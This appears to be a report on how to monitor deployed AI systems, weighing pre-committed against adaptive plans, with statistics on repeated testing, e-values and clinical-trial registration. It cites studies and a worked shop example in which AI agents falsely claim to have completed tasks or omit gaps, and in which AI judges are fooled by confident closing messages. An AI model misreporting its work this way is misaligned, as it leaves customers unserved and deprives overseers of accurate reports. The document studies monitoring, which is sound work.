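# Pre-committed and adaptive monitoring plans for deployed AI systems

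## What a monitoring plan fixes and what it leaves open

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once people use it for real work. Developers also test their systems before release, but those tests can't reproduce everything users will do, and a model may give different answers to the same request. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, therefore calls for measurement to continue after release, to check that a system works as expected, track unforeseen outputs and find unexpected consequences of using it in new settings.

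A *monitoring plan* is a document that specifies what someone will measure in a deployed system, how often, who will do it, and which results trigger which actions. Such plans are rare even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a post-deployment surveillance plan. At workshops that NIST held in 2025, practitioners complained that they often did not know what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly.

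A developer writing a monitoring plan has to choose how much of it to settle before release. Settling more in advance makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the developer did what it committed to, but gives the developer less freedom to respond to failures it did not foresee.

Medicine has long experience with this choice. Before starting a clinical trial, researchers commonly record in a public registry which outcomes they will measure. Once a drug is on sale, regulators collect reports of suspected harm from doctors, patients and manufacturers and search them for patterns nobody predicted. Monitoring by AI developers is newer and borrows from both approaches. Developers run automated checks on live use, publish incident reports, and write safety frameworks that set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

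### The parts of a plan

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to handle customer service. The assistant chats with customers, looks up orders, changes addresses and issues refunds. Its developer worries that it will refund the wrong amount or reply rudely, and writes a monitoring plan around those two worries. The plan needs *metrics*, which are defined quantities computed from the system's use, and *thresholds*, which are the values of a metric at which the plan requires an action.

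| Part of the plan | What the developer fixes before release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | The payment ledger, and a random sample of 1,000 replies a week | Whether to keep whole conversations |
| Metrics | Share of issued refunds with a wrong amount; share of sampled replies that a human rater marks as rude | Every other kind of failure |
| Thresholds | 2% for refunds, 0.5% for rudeness | Separate limits for separate languages |
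| Schedule | Weekly figures for one year | Extra measurement after a model update |
| Actions | Above 2%, staff approve every refund by hand | What happens when rudeness passes its limit |
| Who decides | The head of customer service | Who may suspend the plan |

A developer can fix any of these parts without the others. It might promise to publish the refund error rate every week without saying what rate is too high. It might name a limit and no action, as this one does for rudeness. How firmly a developer is committed therefore depends on how many parts it settles and how it words them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers rewrite their safety frameworks, gives an example from Google DeepMind. One version set a threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version kept the threshold but dropped the number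 and referred only to "historical rates". That gives readers much less to check than the first version, under which they could have argued about whether progress had doubled.

Data collection limits all the other parts, because the shop can't compute a new metric for last March from conversations it deleted in April. Who produced the data also matters. If the shop stored only the assistant's summaries of its own work, any errors in them would affect every metric, and such errors can be common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in its tests, AI agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or omitted the gap.

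In a *pre-committed plan*, the developer fixes and records the metrics, thresholds and actions before deployment. In an *adaptive plan*, the metrics or thresholds may change after deployment in response to what people see. In *planned adaptation*, which falls between the two, the plan changes under rules that the developer wrote down beforehand. For instance, the shop could write that it will double its sample of replies for four weeks after every model update. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly recommends recalibrating thresholds for AI systems generally, both at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events like a model update or a change to a safety filter.

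Clinical researchers use "adaptive" more narrowly. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, limits an "adaptive design" to changes that the trial's protocol describes before the trial starts. It does not cover amendments, even sensible ones, that an independent monitoring committee proposes in response to surprising interim results. An adaptive plan for an AI system can include such unplanned changes.

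### How each kind of plan can fail

For three months the shop's figures look good. Then an update causes the assistant to tell customers that it has completed awkward requests when it has done nothing. For example, it says that it has issued a refund or changed an address when it hasn't.

Neither metric shows the problem. The false confirmations are polite, so the rudeness rate stays the same, and the refund error rate improves. Suppose 1,000 customers a week are owed a refund, and the assistant gets 1% of the amounts wrong in 900 simple cases and 10% wrong in 100 difficult ones. Before the update, that makes 9 plus 10 errors in 1,000 refunds, or 1.9%, just under the limit. After the update, the 100 difficult refunds never reach the payment ledger, so the metric counts only 9 errors in 900 refunds, or 1%. The reported error rate nearly halves, while 100 customers a week wait for refunds that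 were never issued.

Real systems behave this way in tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families. When the models failed a task, their closing message falsely claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The share was 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, though one such setting cannot prove that the checking made the difference. Using a second AI model to read the conversations and judge whether the assistant had done its job would not have made the shop safe either. Advani tested five such judges with five styles of instruction, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

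Newer models do better but still have the problem. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots requests such as a reminder for the next morning. Without a tool for the job or information about their own limits, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or a false claim of completion in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The tests used prepared requests, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often customers encounter the failure in live service.

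For the shop, the false confirmations are an *unanticipated failure*, meaning a harmful behaviour that no metric in the plan was designed to detect. The term applies even though researchers had already published on false claims of completion and the shop's developer could have read their work, because it depends on what the plan was designed to detect. The failure is not especially hard to measure once someone has identified it. Tang and colleagues do so by comparing what a reply claims with the record of the tools that the chatbot actually called.

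A developer bound to old metrics can thus meet all of them while harm grows. Participants in the NIST workshops named two tendencies that contribute to this problem. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data are already available, which in the shop's case was the payment ledger.

The opposite failure can happen without any change in the assistant. Suppose the shop had not chosen its metrics in advance and finds at the end of the quarter that 3% of its refunds were wrong. It publishes only its figures on response times, politeness and how many customers said thank you. Every published number is true, and a reader would conclude that the assistant is doing well. Such choices don't require bad faith. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI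 Evaluation* (2026), researchers who have not settled on a main outcome in advance face a "large temptation" to explore several and report selectively. If the shop had committed to the refund metric and then reported politeness instead, it would have committed *outcome switching*, which means reporting different measures from those fixed in advance without disclosing the change.

Whether a change to a measure is acceptable depends mostly on whether it is disclosed, because people often have good reasons to make one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for registering AI experiments before they begin, describes a researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt before settling on one. The researcher may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about the other fourteen to judge the result. Similarly, a shop that sees reason to add a metric for false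 confirmations in month four should add it, and should keep the old figures and the date of the change visible.

### From a suspicion to a finding

The shop has to look beyond its existing metrics to learn that it needs the new one. *Open search* means looking through usage data without deciding in advance which failure to look for. An employee might read 200 random conversations a week, or sort complaints into groups and see which group is growing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends adding reports from users, trusted researchers and business partners, since they may notice problems that automated systems miss.

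Suppose the employee finds eleven customers who wrote back with some version of "you told me this was done". This is a *signal*, a pattern that suggests a problem and calls for investigation but doesn't yet establish that the problem exists. The assistant may have done everything it claimed, and the shop's confirmation emails may have gone out two days late. In that case the signal is a *false alarm*, meaning a crossed threshold or a signal with no real problem behind it.

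The eleven complaints raised the suspicion about the assistant, so counting them again cannot settle it. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, describes the general problem as postdiction, in which a researcher forms a hypothesis to explain new data and then becomes overconfident in it. *Confirmation* avoids this problem by testing the signal on data that did not help suggest it. The shop could draw 400 of the following week's conversations in which the assistant claimed to have completed something, and check each claim against the order system.

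Even this small test involves commitments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks researchers who want to confirm a hypothesis to name the outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result before they see it. It also asks them to say how they will treat malformed or refused responses. For the shop, that means deciding beforehand what counts as a false claim and how many false claims establish a problem. An open search can therefore end in a small pre-committed study, and a plan may contain both.

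### When commitment supports accountability

A monitoring plan that is simply filed away does not hold anyone accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability much more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens does not consider openness alone sufficient, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. Applied to monitoring, this definition implies four practical conditions.

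The plan has to be a dated public record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register their harm categories and decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment, so that nobody can change the question after seeing the results. The date matters as much as the publication. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

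Even when each version is dated, readers still have to work out what changed between them. Zhu looked at eight safety framework revisions for which the developer had published some account of the changes, and judged that 64% of the material changes could not be identified from that account. The share fell to 30% on a looser standard that counted a change as identified if the account mentioned the general class of commitment. On the stricter standard, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment could not be identified, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models and without a second human coder, and safety frameworks are not monitoring plans, so the exact percentages are only weak evidence for the shop's case. The difficulty of identifying changes would still apply to any plan that its owner can rewrite.

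Next, the developer has to report the refund error rate as originally defined in the record, every week, including the bad weeks. Someone independent then has to compare the reports with the record. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats the conflict of interest as a problem that better methods cannot remove. For the shop, an auditor with access to the ledger might make the comparison.

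Finally, a broken commitment has to have consequences. Bovens counts the possibility of consequences, from fines to public embarrassment, as part of accountability. If the shop can miss its own limit for six weeks, publish the fact and carry on as before, its plan informs the public without constraining the shop. Even if all four conditions held, the false confirmations would still go unnoticed, because an auditor who compares the results with the plan sees only what the plan measures.

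### Two senses of "adaptive"

Engineers often call monitoring adaptive when a statistical test adjusts its alarm threshold to shifting data while the metric stays the same. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) presents one such method. It sets each metric's threshold using a moving average that gives recent values the most weight, then looks for unusual combinations across metrics. In simulations and real logs, the method cut anomaly detection time from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds and the false positive rate from 4.5% to 0.9%, compared with static thresholds.

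A simple version for the shop would keep a running baseline *B* for the refund error rate *x* and update it each week *t*:

*B*ₜ = 0.2 *x*ₜ + 0.8 *B*ₜ₋₁

The alarm sounds when the week's rate exceeds the previous baseline by half a percentage point. A sudden jump triggers it at once, but a slow decline in quality may never trigger it, because the baseline rises with the errors. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 points a week, the gap between rate and baseline settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25 points, half of what the alarm needs. After a year the shop gets 3.6% of its refunds wrong, and the alarm has not sounded. The fixed limit of 2% would have triggered an action in week 21.

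A developer can write such a formula into its plan before release, and the moving threshold is then a planned adaptation like any other. But to start counting false confirmations, the shop would have to change what it measures, which the formula does not provide for. Changing what is measured is the other sense of "adaptive", and the one meant by "adaptive plan" throughout this report. The conflict between keeping commitments and catching unforeseen problems arises mainly with this kind of change.

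## What statistics says about fixed tests and open search

The shop's weekly figures vary even when the assistant stays the same. If it gets 1.9% of refunds wrong in the long run, it may make 15 errors in 1,000 refunds one week and 24 the next, and in roughly a third of weeks the count will exceed the 2% limit by chance. Statisticians use a *significance test* to separate chance variation from real problems. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the true error rate is no higher than 2%. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the true rate is exactly 2%. A shop that tests at the 5% level raises an alarm only when the p-value falls below 5%, which takes about 28 wrong refunds in a week, rather than the 21 that would exceed the 2% limit.

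The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test chosen beforehand and run once. Monitoring involves many metrics and many weeks, and both raise the chance of at least one false alarm.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the shop tracks 20 independent metrics, tests each once at the 5% level, and nothing is wrong. Each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, so the chance of no alarms across all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The chance of a false alarm is usually lower for metrics that rise and fall together, because their false alarms tend to coincide.

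Fixing the 20 metrics in advance lets everyone know how many tests there were, which any correction must take into account, but it does not lower the 64%. *Performing multiple test in a single experiment* gives the example of 100 useless drugs compared with a placebo at the 5% level, of which about five will appear to work. Someone who reads only about those five cannot tell that 95 others failed.

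Testing one metric repeatedly has a similar effect. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments will show a "significant" difference if researchers test the data several times as it accumulates. Statisticians call each test a *look*.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that brings the total back to 5% |
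|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The chance of a false alarm is 37% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000, and a false alarm is certain with unlimited looks. Five looks give a 14% chance, rather than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because the looks in a trial overlap, since the fifth includes all the patients from the first four. Pocock's figures assume normally distributed outcomes and equally spaced looks, though he found that broadly similar results hold for other kinds of data. Klim McPherson had reached almost the same result in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He found that ten looks give a chance of nearly 20%, and that testing at a level of 1.07% would correct it.

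In AI monitoring, the chance of a false alarm depends on how much data successive tests share. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who checks a model daily at the 5% level will "almost certainly" get false alarms within a year. That is right if each day's test uses mostly new data. If every test uses all the data since release, the chance is between 37% and 53%, based on Pocock's figures. Engineers commonly use a rolling window, which drops old data as new data comes in. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a test at the 5% level after every new observation and got false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

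### Dividing up the error budget

The oldest way to limit false alarms across many metrics is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable overall chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 20 metrics and a total of 5%, the shop tests each at 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the metrics are related. But the stricter threshold means that real problems have to be larger, or the samples bigger, before a test detects them.

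A shop that can tolerate a few wasted investigations might prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/20 of 5%, the second with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. It then flags every metric up to the last one that falls below its limit. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7%, 0.9% and 1.2%, and the rest are above 10%. The first five limits are 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75%, 1% and 1.25%, so the procedure flags all five metrics, while Bonferroni flags only the first. But the shop must accept that on average up to one alarm in twenty will be false. Unlike Bonferroni, the basic procedure also needs the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

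For repeated looks at the data, the counterpart is *alpha spending*, where alpha (α) is the total chance of a false alarm that the researchers will accept. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares an alpha of 5% to $5 in a bank account, of which a trial might spend $1 at each of three early looks and keep $2 for the end. *Sequential monitoring of response-adaptive randomized clinical trials* (2010) defines a spending function α(*t*) as any increasing function that starts at zero and reaches α when *t*, the share of the planned data collected so far, reaches 1. A look at *t*₂ that follows one at *t*₁ spends α(*t*₂) − α(*t*₁). Researchers have to choose the function beforehand, but they don't have to fix the number of looks or space them equally.

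With five equal looks and a total of 5%, a linear function spends one percentage point at each look. A Pocock-type function spends about 1.5 points at the first look, and an O'Brien–Fleming-type function only about 0.001. Trials mostly use the last type, according to *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025), because a trial that stops early has little data on benefits and risks and should show a large effect to compensate. The developer of a new AI system may instead want to spend more at the early looks, since it has good reason to monitor most closely just after release.

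Pocock applied such a correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, in which tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one and 31 of 59 on the other. A single test would give a p-value of about 4%. Under a plan for five looks at the data, the limit was 1.58%, so Pocock called the difference "interesting but inconclusive". In modern trials, an independent data monitoring committee usually reviews the interim data.

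Alpha spending fits deployed AI systems less well than it fits trials, because *t* is a share of a planned total and a deployed system may have no planned end. The shop could give each year its own 5% budget, but it would then take on a new 5% risk every year.

### Tests that stay valid at any time

A newer family of methods, based on *e-values*, removes the need to plan the looks. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains e-values through betting. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the money a gambler holds after staking $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against it.

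In the shop example, the gambler bets against the claim that at most 2% of refunds are wrong. Suppose the gambler sizes each bet as if the true rate were 4%. Each wrong refund then multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.96 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 ÷ 0.98) = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

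*Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck. If *E*ₜ is the capital after *t* refunds and the null hypothesis is true, then

Pr(*E*ₜ ≥ 1/α for some *t*) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If every gambler quits on reaching $20, their average final capital is still at most $1, because quitting can't turn a fair game into a profitable one. If more than 5% of gamblers reached $20, those gamblers' capital alone would bring the average above $1. The shop can therefore check the capital after every refund, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at $20.

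The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test catches real problems. If the true rate is 4%, the capital reaches $20 after about 380 refunds. At 3%, it takes about 3,800. At 2.5%, the capital tends to shrink even though the shop is over its limit, because the bet was designed for a bigger problem. The gambler may adjust the bets using past results but has to place each bet before seeing the refund it concerns, so even this very flexible kind of test requires a commitment in advance.

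Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial to measure how much less often a flexible test detects a real effect. The treatment raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, each group had up to 200 patients, and the data were checked 20 times with a target false alarm rate of 2.5%. Uncorrected testing gave 14.8% false alarms. A conventional design with a planned schedule detected the effect in 86% of trials, and the e-value test in 72%. When the e-value test's bet used about a third of the best stake, detection fell to 12%. Their results suggest using a planned schedule when people will stick to it, and e-values when they are likely to look at the data whenever something worries them.

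E-values are also easy to combine. As *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out, the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if they depend on each other, so no separate correction for multiple tests is needed. However, averaging makes a change in a single metric harder to detect. If the shop averages the capital from 20 metrics and only one metric gets worse, that metric's capital must reach about $400 to bring the average to $20, which is the same threshold a Bonferroni correction would require.

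### What open search costs

The price of searching more widely is easiest to calculate when someone can list all the hypotheses. Consider a one-sided test, which looks only for a change for the worse, with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size. If the estimate is approximately normally distributed, the required sample size is proportional to

(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²,

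where *z*₁ is the critical value, the number of standard errors that a result must exceed to raise an alarm, and *z*₂ = 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. For one hypothesis at 5%, *z*₁ is 1.64 and the square is 6.18. For 1,000 hypotheses, Bonferroni lowers the level to 0.005%, *z*₁ rises to 3.89, and the square is 22.4. The ratio is 3.6.

| Hypotheses tested | Level per test | Critical value | Data needed, relative to one test |
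|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 5.33 | 6.2 |

To detect a rise in wrong refunds from 2% to 3%, the shop needs roughly 1,200 refunds for a single test and 4,400 for one test among 1,000. (This treats the variance as constant, and the normal approximation gets less reliable at such extreme significance levels.) Testing 1,000 questions instead of one therefore takes less than four times as many refunds, which is a surprisingly small increase.

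The calculation assumes that every test can use all the data. If the 1,000 hypotheses concern 1,000 separate groups of customers, each group needs the larger sample, and the total sample is 3,600 times what a single test needs. But a monitor that doesn't divide the data can miss a problem. Li simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when an expensive AI judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected the decline at the same budgets.

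A more basic difficulty is that much open search has no list of hypotheses. The employee who reads 200 random conversations might notice rudeness, wrong prices, odd punctuation, or customers who say "you told me this was done". Nobody knows how many patterns the employee would have noticed, so there is no number to divide by in a Bonferroni correction.

### Confirmation on fresh data

Testing on fresh data solves this problem. The next week's conversations had no influence on which pattern stood out, however many the employee considered. If the search leads to one suspicion, the shop can test it on those conversations at the full 5% significance level. If it leads to five, the shop can test each at 1%, which takes 1.6 times as much data as a single test at 5%, regardless of how many patterns the employee considered.

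To test for the suspected false confirmations, the shop planned to check 400 new cases in which the assistant claimed to have completed something. Suppose it decides beforehand to tolerate a false-claim rate of 1%, since its order system contains some errors of its own, and to conclude that there is a problem if it finds nine or more false claims. If the true rate were 1%, the shop would expect four false claims and would find nine or more only about 2% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, it would expect 20 and would almost certainly find nine or more.

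Chance usually exaggerates the patterns that stand out in a search, so the second sample should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first one suggested. Fresh data also doesn't correct a bad measurement. If the order system records address changes a day late, the assistant will seem to make false claims in both samples. Customers may also continue to be harmed while the shop waits for the new data, which is a reason to take simple precautions before confirmation is complete.

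E-values help when a confirmation falls just short. Suppose the first 400 cases bring the gambler's capital to $8. The shop can draw another 400 and keep betting with the $8, even though it decided to continue only because the first result looked promising. This is not valid with ordinary p-values unless the extra look was planned. Sokolova and Sokolov caution that the evidence has to concern the same null hypothesis throughout, and that successive studies seldom ask exactly the same question. A model update between the two samples could break that condition.

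### Rare behaviour

For very rare failures, the difficulty is to see even one case. If a behaviour occurs independently in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to fall to 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

If a behavior occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a developer would need to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The shop, which samples 1,000 replies a week, would need almost six years to check that many. If the developer finds no cases in 300,000 conversations, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

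The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every case. A reviewer who misses half of them would need 600,000 conversations instead of 300,000. False positives are a bigger obstacle for automated checks. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 300 false flags in the 300,000, alongside an expected three real cases, and someone would have to read every flagged conversation.

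A service with a million conversations a day would have ten such cases daily, so large developers are limited more by reviewers than by data. If they know where to look, for example in conversations that led to a complaint, they can find more cases than they would by random sampling. But such targeted samples don't give a direct estimate of how common the behaviour is.

### From medical AI to language models

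Some researchers want to make formal tests the normal way to monitor AI. Dolin and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals check their AI tools too sporadically, and often by hand. Their framework has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed since before release, for instance because the hospital now treats older patients or because a disease presents differently. A change may be harmless, so the second stage tests whether performance has dropped by more than a margin τ:

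*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ,

where *M*₀ is performance before release and *M*₁ is performance now. The user sets τ according to what would matter clinically. The hospital then looks for the patient groups in which the model does worst, since a stable average can hide a decline in one group.

Such a plan pre-commits to a margin and error rates but can still search across many groups. The main practical obstacle is that measuring performance requires the right answers, which in medicine may arrive late, cost a lot or never come. The basic tests also compare one sample from before release with one from after, so a hospital that repeated them every week would run into the problem Pocock described. For large numbers of simultaneous monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the false discovery rate as new tests arrive.

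One alternative, the *conformal test martingale*, gives each new case a score for how unusual it is and ranks that score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets on the ranks can't expect to profit. One objection to this method is that it can't tell a change in the patients from a change in the disease. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection by running two such tests side by side, one on the model's inputs alone and one on its errors. When the first crosses a preset threshold, the second starts to reweight its reference data to allow for the new mix of inputs, and it raises an alarm only if the reweighting fails to account for the change. An alarm from the second test with no sign of trouble in the first suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In this report's terms, the reweighting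 is a planned adaptation.

On three datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 cases. An earlier sequential test that tracked errors directly took an average of 537 to 803 cases under the same 1% limit on false alarms. Unweighted martingales were just as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of weighting is fewer needless alarms. Prinster and colleagues later found that their main theorem lacked a necessary assumption. They added it and reported that the experiments were unaffected.

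More recent work deals with changes that come late, which take longer to detect. In a normal week with 19 errors in 1,000 refunds, the capital of the shop's gambler falls to less than a thousandth of its value. If the error rate jumps to 4% after four such weeks, the gambler first has to win back those losses, and the alarm takes about 3,900 refunds instead of 380. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the same effect for martingales with a constant bet, which need more data after the change if the quiet period before it was longer.

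Farran handles this by starting a new bet at every step and dividing the initial $1 among them, giving the *k*th bet 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of a dollar. If the shop started one bet a week, the fifth would get 1/30 of a dollar and would have to grow 600-fold to raise the alarm on its own. At an error rate of 4%, that takes about 810 refunds, less than a week's worth. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. Farran's monitor checks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens, but it reacts only to changes, so a model that has been overconfident since release will not set it off. It was also much slower to detect changes that affected only part of the data.

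A second weakness is that cases from after a change gradually join the reference data and begin to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) offers a test that avoids this and keeps its limit on false alarms for any bet chosen in advance. Most such limits apply only up to the first alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that a monitor that restarts after each alarm must also divide its error budget over the restarts. Not every method in use has a proven limit. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies how to monitor the filters that screen for harmful content, and the false-alarm rates it reports hold only for the streams and durations tested.

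Dolin and colleagues leave out language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next and rarely have a single correct label. Developers often use a second model to judge the answers instead, so a falling score may mean that the judge has changed rather than the model being tested. To tell which changed, Li has the current judge rescore one answer at regular intervals from a fixed set that people have already scored. Since these answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of a judge model with the next, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, it correctly did so in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

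All of these tests need a number to work on. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general procedure as defining a score, estimating its normal behaviour and then testing for lasting departures from it. The guarantees apply only once someone has defined the score. When the shop's assistant stopped issuing some refunds, the measured error rate fell. The gambler who bets on refund errors would therefore lose money faster, and no choice of stake, schedule or error budget would make that test detect the missing refunds.

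## What audits of registered clinical trials found

Statistical corrections for multiple metrics and repeated looks at the data work only if people keep to the tests they chose beforehand. Clinical trials provide the most evidence on whether they do. For about twenty years, researchers have had to register their trial plans publicly, and others have compared those plans with the published papers.

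### What researchers declare, and where

A clinical trial usually has one or two *primary outcomes*, the measures by which the researchers will judge the treatment, and a dozen or so *secondary outcomes*. To register a trial, the researchers enter both lists in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins, along with the trial's design and funding. As NEJM Clinician notes, they also say when they will measure each outcome. This matters because a drug may help at week four and do nothing by week twelve, so researchers who waited to see the data before choosing a week could pick the result they wanted. The registry dates each entry and keeps earlier versions after edits.

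The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 created the main U.S. registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. A 2007 law extended the registration requirement to most later-stage drug trials and required sponsors to post their results. But medical journals probably did more to get researchers to comply, since researchers need to publish. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told its member journals to reject any trial that investigators had not registered before enrolling patients.

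The editors wanted to stop researchers from leaving unfavourable trials unpublished and from selectively reporting favourable outcomes in the trials they did publish. Even a useless drug will probably seem to work on at least one of 20 independent measures, so readers need to know which measure the researchers chose in advance.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

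Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the trial researchers had been free to choose the main result at the end, nearly half of them could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate registration from everything else that changed around 2000. All the trials in the sample after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so registered and unregistered trials from the same period can't be compared. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the possibility that results changed because later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in each period. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new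 treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

The earlier and later trials also differed in what they measured. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of deaths. Only four of the 25 later trials did. This difference doesn't explain the whole decline, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

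A more damaging problem is that 18 of the 25 "registered" trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Registration before publication could stop researchers from switching outcomes at the very end, but it can't show that they chose those outcomes before seeing any data.

The sample is also small, so the true rate behind 2 successes in 25 trials could be as high as 26%. As a rough comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports that 33 of 120 very large trials across medicine (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration may well have removed some false successes from heart research, but the fall from 57% to 8% is not a reliable measure of its effect.

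### Published outcomes against registered ones

A more direct method is to compare the outcomes in each published trial with those in its registry entry. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) did this for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in leading journals in 2008, three years after the editors' rule took effect. Only 147 of the trials (46%) were adequately registered, meaning that the researchers registered them before the trial ended and clearly stated the primary outcome. Another 89 had no registration, and most of the rest had a late or vague one.

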